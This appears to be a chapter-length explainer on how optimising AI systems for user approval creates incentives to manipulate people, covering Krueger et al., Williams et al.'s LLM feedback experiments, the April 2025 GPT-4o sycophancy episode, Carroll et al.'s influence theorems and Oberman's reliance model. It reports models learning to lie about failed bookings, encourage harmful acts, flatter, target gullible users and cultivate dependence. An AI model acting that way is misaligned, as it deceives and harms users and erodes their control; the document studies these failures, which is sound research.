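*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that making a learner short-sighted, so that it gains nothing from the later effects of changing people, does not always prevent it from changing them. The paper defines *auto-induced distributional shift* as a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by the algorithm's own behaviour. Such a shift can be welcome, as when a collision warning leads to fewer crashes. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if it exists but the learning method would not come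 to act on it, and *revealed* if the method would, given enough experience.

The main test by Krueger and colleagues is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. An agent that always defects therefore gets −½ per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation stands for any action that lowers the current reward but changes the environment in a way that raises later rewards. They set the discount factor to 0, which gives future rewards no weight, so the agent was supposed to defect, and simple learners almost always did.

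They then added population-based training, a common method for tuning machine-learning systems. This outer loop trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, while varying settings such as the learning rate. The reward and the discount factor stayed the same, but in large populations the agents often came to cooperate. Agents that had cooperated were in better situations when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them. A second test, in which learners predicted two random numbers, gave a similar result. The correct prediction was zero for both, but predicting above 0.5 for one made the other less variable at the next step. Predictions stayed near zero under plain training but often moved away from it when the outer loop was added.

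The outer loop does not have to look further ahead than the learner, since cooperation also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated a step earlier, so its current reward already includes the benefit. They found the same effect without an outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method, kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of 0. A short horizon in the objective is therefore not enough to prevent this behavior if a policy's score includes the results of its own earlier actions.

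They also simulated a news recommender. Users of several types clicked on articles according to their interests, and the recommender, a very small neural network, had to predict the clicks. Showing an article at the top raised the user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests matched the article became more likely to return. With population-based training, predictions improved faster, the mix of users shifted faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user remained.

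These are early results from toy systems. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into their news simulation, so it shows that a selection loop can speed up drift where drift is possible, but it is not evidence of whether real news readers change this way. The effect also depended on the recommender's accuracy, and below 60% the loop was associated with less drift. Their countermeasure, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier actions, worked well in the two small tests but not in the news simulation.

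### Training a language model on user ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested something closer to a commercial chatbot. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training. In each round they collected its conversations with simulated users, labelled the best-rated ones thumbs up and the worst-rated ones thumbs down, trained the model on those labels, and used the new model in the next round. The users were also language models. In a summary of the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, they explain that they asked a model to put itself in the user's place and rate each reply out of ten.

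Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared in all four kinds of conversation they tried:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as drug use or violence, and the model learned to encourage them.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, including extreme ones.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, or to talk them out of the trip.
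- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

Only some of these cases involve changing people to raise a later score. The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the model could gain only by matching wishes and opinions the user already had. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's terms, this is learning, however harmful the advice. The smoking case is steering, because the advice changed what the user did and the improved rating came soon enough for training to count it. A second language model determined whether the user went ahead, and users who did had a good experience and then rated the rest of the conversation higher. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

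The booking case involves a different kind of delay, because the user gave a good rating before discovering the lie. Collecting feedback until the day of travel would have led to a bad rating, so collecting it over too short a period can itself encourage bad behaviour. A longer period would correct this only for harms that users eventually notice and hold against the system.

In another experiment, only a fraction of users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues gave these users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2% of the population, the model learned to recognize and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did not have to be told outright that they were gullible. Their small share offers little protection, because a model that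 can tell the groups apart loses no reward from the other 98%.

To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but the behaviour did not fall much even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model being trained stopped lying and became better at steering users away from booking, which is harder to spot than lying.

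The experiments used simulated users, so the result applies to real people only if some of them give similar ratings. That seems likely for a small minority, and 2% of users was enough to produce the result. It is less clear how far the findings extend to slow changes in people, because no conversation in the main experiments had more than two steps. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much further. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, but all of these models are small and old by 2026 standards.

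### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A few months later, OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model was noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

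OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that its changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward was probably not the only cause. The programmer Simon Willison quotes another passage, in which OpenAI says that several changes, including some to memory and data freshness, had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic.

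User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of good results in A/B tests, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Because the A/B tests relied on the same kind of evidence as the training, they were a weak check on the fault that training on ratings had introduced.

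The episode is good evidence that training on ratings can produce behaviour developers don't want. It is much weaker evidence that the model changed its users in ways that raised its score, because the update lasted only a few days and people may just have liked the flattery when they read it. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first attributed the behaviour to relying too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Considering how use develops is sensible if someone checks how the users are doing. But if the company only trained on approval over a longer period, it would also begin to reward the model for making users easier to please.

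### How far the feedback has to reach

Training can favour an action for how it changes people only if the training score includes the results of that change. Suppose the homework company compares its present assistant with a version that discourages pupils from trying on their own. Pupils dislike this at first, so in each of the first four weeks the new version's average rating out of 100 is 3 points lower than the present assistant's. After that, they have stopped trying and are easier to please, so its rating is 1 point higher every week.

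If the company adds up the ratings from a four-week trial, the new version loses by 12 points. It needs twelve more weeks to make that up, so it wins any trial longer than sixteen weeks. But if the company looks only at the final week of a six-week trial, the new version wins, even though its total is still 10 points behind. Krueger and colleagues' outer loop likewise scored each learner by its result at the end of an interval.

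An agent that plans ahead needs no trial if it can predict how pupils will react. With a weekly discount factor γ, the discouraging version has the higher expected total when

$$-3(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3) + \frac{\gamma^4}{1-\gamma} > 0,$$

which simplifies to γ⁴ > 3/4, or γ above about 0.93. Below that value, the version that lets pupils try is better for both the ratings and their competence. Above it, the two come apart. An agent that learns by trial and error over many weeks faces the same calculation, but it has to encounter the later ratings before it can learn from them, and its training method has to connect them with what it did in the first month. The instability that Williams and colleagues met at ten steps suggests that this was still difficult in 2024.

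A short trial is also unsafe if the same pupils keep the same version from one trial to the next. In the seventh week, pupils who have had the discouraging version since the start already give it higher ratings, so a trial that covers only that week will favour it. Krueger and colleagues saw this effect when they selected after every step.

Feedback collected over a long period can just as easily favour good teaching. A version that makes pupils struggle for a month may get poor ratings until they notice they understand more, so it too would fail a four-week trial. The effect on autonomy depends on whether the people who later give higher scores have become more or less capable and independent.

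Training on short-term feedback can still change people, since one evening's ratings can be enough to favour ready-made solutions. Williams and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour often carried over to kinds of conversation they had not trained the model on. A model that learned to play down drawbacks when doing so raised its reward two messages later might do the same with a user it advises for months, even though its training never covered a period that long.

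## When changing what a person wants raises the score

When an agent changes what a person wants, it also changes the standard by which she judges it. This may not have happened to the football fans who finish more videos because of the platform's predictions. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget this and order fast food. Whether the assistant orders the food or refuses, it goes against one of her requests. But an assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she no longer wants to eat well. She would then be truly satisfied, though this outcome might have horrified her at the start.

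*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for fitting models to individual users, but it warns of a similar process, which it calls "preference laundering." In this process, the system's own objectives become part of what the user wants over a long interaction, and the system then appears to be serving the user's wishes.

### A model in which the person can change

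Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step and collects rewards from one fixed reward function. They add the person's *cognitive state* θ, which covers everything that affects how she judges the agent's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The result, a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*, has five parts:

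- a set *S* of states of the world,
- a set Θ of cognitive states,
- a set *A* of actions,
- a transition rule *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person,
- a reward function *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) for each θ, which gives the score that a person in that cognitive state assigns to a step.

A single action can therefore change both the world and the person. A person in one cognitive state can also judge steps that happen while she is in another. For example, Alice has a view today about what the assistant should do next month, when she may be tired and tempted.

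A simpler model would treat θ as one more fact about the world and keep a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues reply that this most naturally amounts to scoring each step by the person's view at that step, which is already a disputable choice. They call the resulting objective the *real-time reward*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where *H* is the horizon, counted in steps. A recommender that learns to maximize total clicks has roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment.

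In this model, a policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … compared with a policy that always does nothing. An influence incentive can therefore arise from side effects alone. An agent whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible would have one if random actions happened to change people, even though it gained nothing from the change. Whether the change itself benefits the agent depends on the rewards.

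### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob becomes or remains a conspiracy theorist if the system shows them. If it does nothing, he stays as he was before or returns to that state. Bob scores each step as follows.

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
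| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the system shows Bob conspiracies at every step, the first scores −100 because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores 100. The total after *H* steps is 100*H* − 200, compared with 10*H* for doing nothing.

| Horizon in steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
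| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 5 | 50 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Influence therefore raises the score when the horizon is three steps or longer. An agent that uses a discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps chooses influence when γ exceeds 0.55, which is a horizon of about 2.2 steps by the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ).

Leaving Bob alone is best for both the score and his authenticity if the horizon is one or two steps. With a longer horizon, the action that maximizes the score differs from the one that preserves his authenticity, starting at the first step, while Bob is still his original self. The original Bob would value ten steps of conspiracies at −1,000, but the real-time total is 800 because it uses his original judgment for only one of the ten steps.

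Shortening the agent's planning horizon does not help Bob once he has changed. At that point, an agent that looks only one step ahead gets 100 for continuing and −100 for stopping, so it continues.

Some readers may object that if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible, Bob should score the first step low enough to outweigh everything that follows. Carroll and colleagues answer that Bob after the change could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep adjusting them forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point means the same before and after the change, which philosophers and economists dispute.

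Another of their examples shows how much depends on this assumption. A person gives the agent 5 for doing nothing and 0 for influencing her. After being influenced, she gives 25 for doing nothing and 20 for more influence. In both states, she prefers by five points that the agent do nothing. Over two steps, however, the agent earns 25 by influencing her first and then doing nothing, but only 10 by doing nothing twice. It gains because influencing her raises her rating of either action by 20 points, even though her preference between them stays the same. Pupils who have stopped trying might likewise rate every kind of help higher, so a rise in average ratings would not even show that they had come to prefer ready-made answers.

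### Theorem 1

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for finite, deterministic processes with two cognitive states. The person starts in θ_A. She moves to θ_B only if the agent takes a particular influence action in a world state that the agent can reach, and she never moves back.

Let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the long-run average real-time reward per step when the agent follows policy π from world state *s* and cognitive state θ. Let Π_A be the policies that never change the person, *s*₀ the starting state and *s′* the state just after the influence action. Theorem 1 states that if there is a policy π and a positive number ε such that

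$$\bar r(\pi, s', \theta_B) - \max_{\pi_A \in \Pi_A} \bar r(\pi_A, s_0, \theta_A) > \varepsilon,$$

then the real-time reward creates an influence incentive when the horizon is long enough. In words, if the long-run average score after the change exceeds the best that the agent could obtain without it, a sufficiently patient agent will change the person.

The proof compares the reward the agent may lose once, while changing what the person wants, with the reward it gains at every step afterwards. In simple cases, if the agent loses *C* and then gains *g* per step, the difference in total score after *H* steps is *gH* − *C*, so influence raises the total score once *H* exceeds *C*/*g*. For Bob, *g* is 90 and *C* is 200, which gives about 2.2 steps. For the version of the homework assistant that discourages pupils from trying on their own, *g* is 1 and *C* is 16, which gives the sixteen weeks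 found earlier.

Real people can recover and often respond unpredictably, so the assumptions are strong. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he returns to his original state when the system stops. Influence still raises the long-run average in his case because the system can keep showing him conspiracies. Suppose each showing fails with probability *p*, leaving Bob as his original self at the next step. The long-run average is then 100(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 100 − 200*p*, and influence remains better than doing nothing as long as *p* is below 0.45. So the result can matter even when a change is temporary, although the theorem does not establish how long a change must last in general.

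The condition also doesn't depend on whether anyone would object to the change. A physiotherapy patient who hates the exercises at first and values them later satisfies it too. The best policy for the real-time score conflicts with authenticity only if the horizon is long enough for the change to raise the score overall and the person would reject the influence that produces the change.

### Clickbait and the length of the horizon

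Clickbait is the opposite case. A misleading headline gets a click today, but the user becomes disillusioned and engages less with later recommendations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good article scores 5 with a trusting user and clickbait scores 7. With a disillusioned user, who never recovers, a good article scores 2 and clickbait scores less. A recommender with a horizon of one step shows clickbait. With a horizon of two steps, it starts with a good article, because that leads to a total of at least 10, while starting with clickbait leads to at most 9. Lost trust lowers later scores, so a longer horizon makes the recommender protect trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

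The longer horizon removes the incentive completely only if the agent never reaches the end of it. An agent with a fixed ten-step horizon would show nine good articles and then clickbait at the tenth step, when it has no future reward left to lose. An agent that replans at every step, always looking at least two steps ahead, keeps showing good articles.

Researchers had disagreed about whether short or long horizons are safer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by separating three effects:

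- **What the agent can do.** Some influence takes time. An agent with a horizon of five steps cannot learn to carry out a change that takes ten, whether that means teaching a difficult concept or wearing down someone's convictions.
- **Whether influence pays.** Influence may cost reward at first, as it does with Bob. A short horizon can end before the later gains cover the cost.
- **Whether costs show up.** Some influence raises the score now and lowers it later, as clickbait does. A short horizon leaves out the later loss.

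The effects can combine. In one constructed example, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. The first two acts of influence lose 10 points each, and further acts earn 9, 8, 7 and so on. An agent with a one-step horizon cannot change the person. With two or more steps it can, but influence scores higher than doing nothing only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Another example, which Carroll and colleagues admit is contrived, makes influence optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one.

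A developer would therefore need to know how each kind of influence develops from start to finish to choose a safe horizon, and a horizon that removes one kind may permit another. Lengthening the horizon to discourage clickbait might give a recommender time to learn to make its users addicted. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a hypothetical case and leave open whether existing recommenders learn such strategies.

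A system's effective horizon can also be longer than the one it plans over. For example, a video service might recommend whichever video it expects to lead to the longest viewing session. It plans only one video ahead, but its prediction already includes the rest of the session. Carroll and colleagues prove that if the service repeatedly deploys and retrains the system, and its predictions become accurate enough, it approaches the policy that maximizes the length of the whole session. The metric then determines the effective horizon. Real services add filters and face changing audiences, so it is uncertain how closely their behavior matches this result.

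### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Bob's system gains by changing the judge. An obvious remedy is to learn what the person wants at the outset and score every later step by that. Carroll and colleagues call this the *initial reward*:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

It protects the original Bob, since every step with conspiracies now scores −100. But if the system first meets Bob when he is already a conspiracy theorist, its best policy is to keep him one. If he recovered by chance, the system would push him back, whatever he now wanted. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again every few months may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for the same thing again.

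They describe a similar danger with a therapy chatbot. A user called Charlie endorses some unhealthy thought patterns when the chatbot learns his preferences. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if Charlie would soon have started to question them.

Lock-in can also lead an agent to prevent new experiences. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot and a human player make soup together. The player starts out caring only about delivering plates of soup, but each time she puts an onion in a pot, she enjoys doing so more. A robot that maximizes her initial preferences could score higher by blocking her from the onions, even when using one would improve the team's result. A robot with the real-time objective might instead block the plates until she learned to like adding onions. Each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so this preference would give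 her more chances to score. Both robots restrict her actions to influence what she wants.

An agent that serves a person's initial preferences can still change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Their Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores each step −10. An agent that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet, which turns him against that ambition, and keeps him writing because his earlier self would have approved. If the numbers in the example are changed, there is no limit to how bad his later life can be by his own later standard.

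A human friend would probably stop encouraging Derek once he had tried poetry and hated it, but the initial-reward objective gives the assistant no reason to stop. One could defend the assistant, since people do sacrifice happiness for work they believe in.

### Eight ways to choose whose judgment counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows the best choice under each one for Bob before he changes, for Derek, and for a recommender with a horizon of at most two steps.

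| Objective | Whose judgment scores each step | Changes Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Shows clickbait? | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Yes, from a horizon of three | No | Only at the last step | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes | No | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Yes | Yes | Lock-in, and possible misery later |
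| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the agent | No | Yes | Yes | It ties the person to a development that may itself be poor |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, with no influence allowed | No | No | No | It rules out welcome change and often leaves nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with a horizon of one | No | Yes | Yes | Some influence pays at once, and the agent is less capable |
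| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Someone has to decide which judgment is correct |
| Unambiguous desirability | That of every cognitive state the person could reach | No | No | No | Doing nothing is often the only policy that passes |

The final reward is the most permissive. Even with a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores highest, because he gives that step 100 once he has changed. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles this objective, since people judge a reply after it has affected them. They would therefore expect this training to produce chatbots that flatter people and hide information. The resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions, such as that the person rating the system is the one talking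 to it.

The natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by allowing for changes in what a person wants that would have happened anyway. An assistant maximizing it still makes Derek a poet, because he would have gone on wanting to be one without the assistant. Any baseline has this limit, since a want can be free of the agent's influence and still be a poor guide to what the agent should do.

Unambiguous desirability replaces the choice of one judge with a requirement of agreement. A policy π passes if

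$$EU_\theta(\pi) \ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where *EU*_θ is the expected total when θ judges every step. From the policies that pass, the full version, which Carroll and colleagues call *ParetoUD*, selects one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without being worse for another. Over ten steps, the original Bob values constant conspiracies at −1,000 and doing nothing at 100, so the conspiracy policy fails.

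The rule does sometimes allow influence. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade her of either. Whether undecided, a cook or a teacher, Taylor would rank staying undecided as the worst outcome. Persuading her of either career therefore satisfies the full rule, and doing nothing does not. But the rule doesn't rank either career above the other, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide which one she pursues. Someone who cares about autonomy might prefer that the system help her think the choice through, but the example doesn't include that option.

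The rule is strict because a policy must be acceptable to the person in every cognitive state they could reach, including states that only manipulation could produce. Suppose the system could teach Bob to check sources, which he would welcome. The policy fails if the conspiracy theorist he might become would rather be left alone, even if the system would never make him one.

### Manipulation and education with the same numbers

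Carroll and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty with their own model. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores doing nothing 10 and a nudge −100. Once she has energy, she scores doing nothing −100 and a nudge 100. These scores and the transitions are the same as in Bob's example.

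Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the numbers and transitions can produce both results, so an agent that could meet either case would get one wrong by following such a rule. Diana may have good reasons to rest, so it isn't obvious that her trainer should nudge her. But people who think the two cases differ are relying on something the model leaves out.

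One reply is that the model is incomplete. A fuller description could record whether the agent lied or hid its purpose, and whether the person could easily leave. Carroll and colleagues agree that more information could separate the cases, but doubt that developers could identify and collect everything relevant. Their doubt seems right for a chatbot that discusses anything with anyone, but a school could at least record whether a homework assistant explained its hints and let pupils refuse them.

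Each person may instead have one true set of preferences, which Bob's and Diana's scores reflect inaccurately. To find it, developers would have to correct every bias in what people report, or put people in an ideal state of knowledge and calm. Carroll and colleagues consider both unrealistic.

Better information would not settle every case. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a 2024 paper on the limits of preference-based alignment, distinguishes change through learning from changes of value, which can come from drift, a decision or a transforming experience. After a change of value, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones, so we can't choose between them by asking which are better informed.

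According to *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), how to respond to a shift in people's moral judgments depends on why it happened and can't be decided from its size alone. An AI system should follow the later judgments if people changed their minds because they had thought through the information. If their views are still forming, developers should keep asking them.

A more direct change would let people judge the influence itself. In the model, Bob can score only the steps, not the change from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future work add *meta-preferences* about such changes. Diana might then say, while calm, that she wants her trainer to push her when she is tired. This is close to the test of authenticity, and it is just as hard to decide when to ask her, because the trainer may also change her view of being pushed.

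### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026) develop this idea in *Constructive Alignment*, arguing that AI systems will inevitably shape preferences and that developers should therefore limit how those systems do so. They criticize Carroll and colleagues for treating preferences as a single layer and for a rule that would usually recommend doing nothing. Kanwal and Tran overstate the second point when they write that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, since inaction does not satisfy it in Taylor's case.

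Their model separates the person's preferences from her beliefs, and divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates the agent's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how the product frames options, so that designers can be responsible for influence that the agent did not choose. The agent then maximizes an estimate of the person's well-being within five limits:

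- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between the layers, for example between an evening's comfort and a long-term plan.
- **Reflective endorsement** limits how much the person would object to what happened, looking back from the end.
- **Bounded influence** limits how far and how fast her preferences move away from a baseline.
- **Epistemic integrity** requires that errors in the factual beliefs behind her preferences do not grow on average.
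- **Empowerment under uncertainty** asks the agent to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants.

The limits separate some of the earlier examples. If the conspiracy theories are false, Bob's factual errors grow and the system violates epistemic integrity, while Diana's trainer can nudge her without misleading her. Derek's assistant can meet that requirement, since he knew that poetry might make him unhappy, but it fails reflective endorsement because he ends up hating the result. But reflective endorsement alone has the same flaw as the final reward, because Bob approves of the change once he has become a conspiracy theorist. The proposal therefore depends on applying the limits together, and an agent that changed Bob's values without giving him false beliefs would be harder to rule out.

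Bounded influence is the limit that deals most directly with change. Kanwal and Tran measure the influence at time *t* as

$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

the distance between the expected preferences under the agent's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. One limit applies to each step and another to the sum over all steps. The baseline need not be doing nothing, and in education it could be a human tutor. Compared with doing nothing, an assistant that makes a pupil love mathematics and one that makes her hate working alone might be equally far from the baseline. Compared with a good tutor, only the second would stand out.

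The tutor helps because someone has already judged that a good tutor's influence is acceptable. Kanwal and Tran openly leave such judgments to others, along with the choice of distance measure and the size of the limits. They also concede that no intervention is an unsuitable baseline when a person is already on a harmful course, as with addiction. Their paper is a sketch with no experiments, so it is unknown whether anyone could estimate these quantities well enough to enforce the limits.

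The formula for bounded influence can also miss changes in preferences, because it compares expected preferences and opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose all users would have stayed neutral about some cause without a recommender, but the recommender makes each of them either a committed supporter or a committed opponent, with equal probability. The expected preference is still neutral, so the measured influence is zero even though every user has changed. The definition that Carroll and colleagues use would count this as influence because it compares the probabilities of each cognitive state.

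## When building reliance raises the score

An agent can also raise its score without changing what a person wants, by getting her to follow its advice more often, if she then rates it more highly. A driver might check an assistant's directions at first, then stop because they are usually right. A year later, she still wants to go to the same places, but she hardly ever overrules the assistant. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) uses this example to introduce a mathematical model of how reliance grows and when an AI system gains by increasing it. The paper is a single-author preprint from August 2026, and its results are proofs and calculations, not observations of users.

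The model tests an old proposal for making AI safe, which is to let a system only answer questions. Someone who has followed thousands of its answers may rarely ignore one, even though, as the proposal's supporters argue, people can ignore any single answer.

### How reliance grows

Let *e*ₜ be the person's reliance in round *t*, a number between 0 and 1. In each round she does what the agent advises with probability *e*ₜ, and otherwise does what she would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

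$$e_{t+1} = (1-d)\,e_t + n\,(1-e_t).$$

Here *n* is how strongly the agent's message builds reliance, for instance by flattering her or keeping her engaged. The factor 1 − *e*ₜ is the share of her behaviour that does not yet follow the advice, so the same message adds less as reliance rises. The number *d* is the fraction of reliance that fades each round. If reliance is 0.5, a message with *n* = 0.1 raises it to 0.55 if nothing fades, and to 0.54 if *d* is 0.02.

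The agent chooses between two kinds of message. It can *answer*, which means giving the most useful reply and building no reliance (*n* = 0). Or it can *cultivate*, which means giving a slightly less useful reply that builds reliance. Its reward is the user's approval in that round:

$$r_t = q + a\,e_t.$$

The number *q* is the approval that the message gets for its content. In Oberman's example, *q* is 1 for an answer and 1 − *c* for a cultivating message, so *c* is the approval the agent immediately gives up by cultivating. The number *a* is the approval bonus, the extra approval that full reliance would add to any message. This bonus reflects the idea that a user who already defers to the agent second-guesses the same answer less and rates it higher.

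Oberman measures control by the value the person can guarantee. The person plans what to do when she doesn't follow the advice, and the agent then sends whatever messages are worst for her. Suppose a pupil chooses each evening between a hard exercise, worth 1 to her, and an easy one, worth 0. Left alone, she would always choose the hard one. If the agent always recommends the easy one, she does the hard one only when she doesn't follow the advice, so she can guarantee a value of 1 − *e* per evening.

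Oberman proves that this guarantee never rises as reliance rises, whatever the person wants, provided the agent can recommend anything she might have done anyway. Under that condition, an agent with more influence can always imitate one with less by sometimes telling her to do what she had already chosen, so it has at least as many ways to make things worse for her.

The loss here is proportional to reliance because each evening starts afresh. When a decision is permanent, a little reliance can cause a much larger loss. Suppose the agent advises the pupil every evening to drop mathematics for good, and each evening she begins as a mathematics pupil is worth 1 to her. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reliance of only 0.05 lowers her expected total from 10 to about 6.9. This adapts an example of Oberman's that has one good state and one bad state, where nobody can leave the bad state.

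### When reliance repays its cost

Suppose the agent sends one cultivating message now and only answers afterwards. It loses *c* in approval now. In the next round reliance is higher by *n*(1 − *e*), which adds *an*(1 − *e*) to approval, and a fraction 1 − *d* of that gain survives each further round. With discount factor γ, the later gains add up to

$$\gamma a n (1-e)\big[1 + \gamma(1-d) + \gamma^2(1-d)^2 + \dots\big] = \frac{\gamma a n (1-e)}{1-\gamma(1-d)}.$$

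Cultivating pays when this sum is greater than *c*. The gain is largest when the person does not rely on the agent at all, so setting *e* to 0 and solving for γ gives the lowest level of patience at which cultivating can pay:

$$\gamma^* = \frac{c}{an + c(1-d)}.$$

If γ is at or below γ\*, the best policy for approval is to answer every time, whatever the person's current reliance. This policy is also best for the person's control, since answering never adds to reliance. If γ is above γ\*, the best policy for approval differs from the best policy for control in the first round with a person who has no reliance yet.

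When reliance doesn't fade, the rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) gives a horizon of 1 + *c*/(*an*) rounds at γ\*. The agent loses *c* once and gains *an* in every later round, so a patient agent accepts the loss. The same comparison appears in Carroll and colleagues' theorem about changing what people want, but here nobody's judgment about what is worth doing has to change.

Once the person relies on the agent to some extent, there is less left to gain. With *d* = 0, setting the gain equal to *c* and solving for *e* gives the reliance at which cultivation stops:

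$$\hat e = 1 - \frac{c(1-\gamma)}{an\gamma}.$$

Oberman proves that the best policy is then to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches ê and to answer in every round after that. The agent does all its cultivating first because reliance that never fades raises the score for longer if it is built sooner.

Firms behave similarly when customers find it hard to change supplier. As Oberman points out, they may charge little at first to win customers and more once it has become harder to leave. In the advice model, the agent does the planning, so the person is in more danger when the agent gives more weight to the future. Patience has the opposite effect in the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's theory of addiction, where the consumer plans her own consumption and is more likely to become addicted if she cares little about the future.

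### Twenty-one rounds of cultivation

Take *a* = 1, *c* = *n* = 0.1, *d* = 0 and γ = 0.9. The patience threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.5, so cultivating pays. The stopping level is

$$\hat e = 1 - \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.9} = \frac{8}{9} \approx 0.889.$$

Each cultivating message removes a tenth of the remaining independence. Starting from no reliance, *k* such messages bring reliance to 1 − 0.9ᵏ. Reliance is 0.878 after 20 messages, just below the stopping level, and 0.891 after 21, so the agent cultivates for 21 rounds.

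| Round | Message | Reliance | Approval | Value the person can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cultivate | 0.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Cultivate | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Cultivate | 0.19 | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| 6 | Cultivate | 0.41 | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| 11 | Cultivate | 0.65 | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| 16 | Cultivate | 0.79 | 1.69 | 0.21 |
| 21 | Cultivate | 0.88 | 1.78 | 0.12 |
| 22 and later | Answer | 0.89 | 1.89 | 0.11 |

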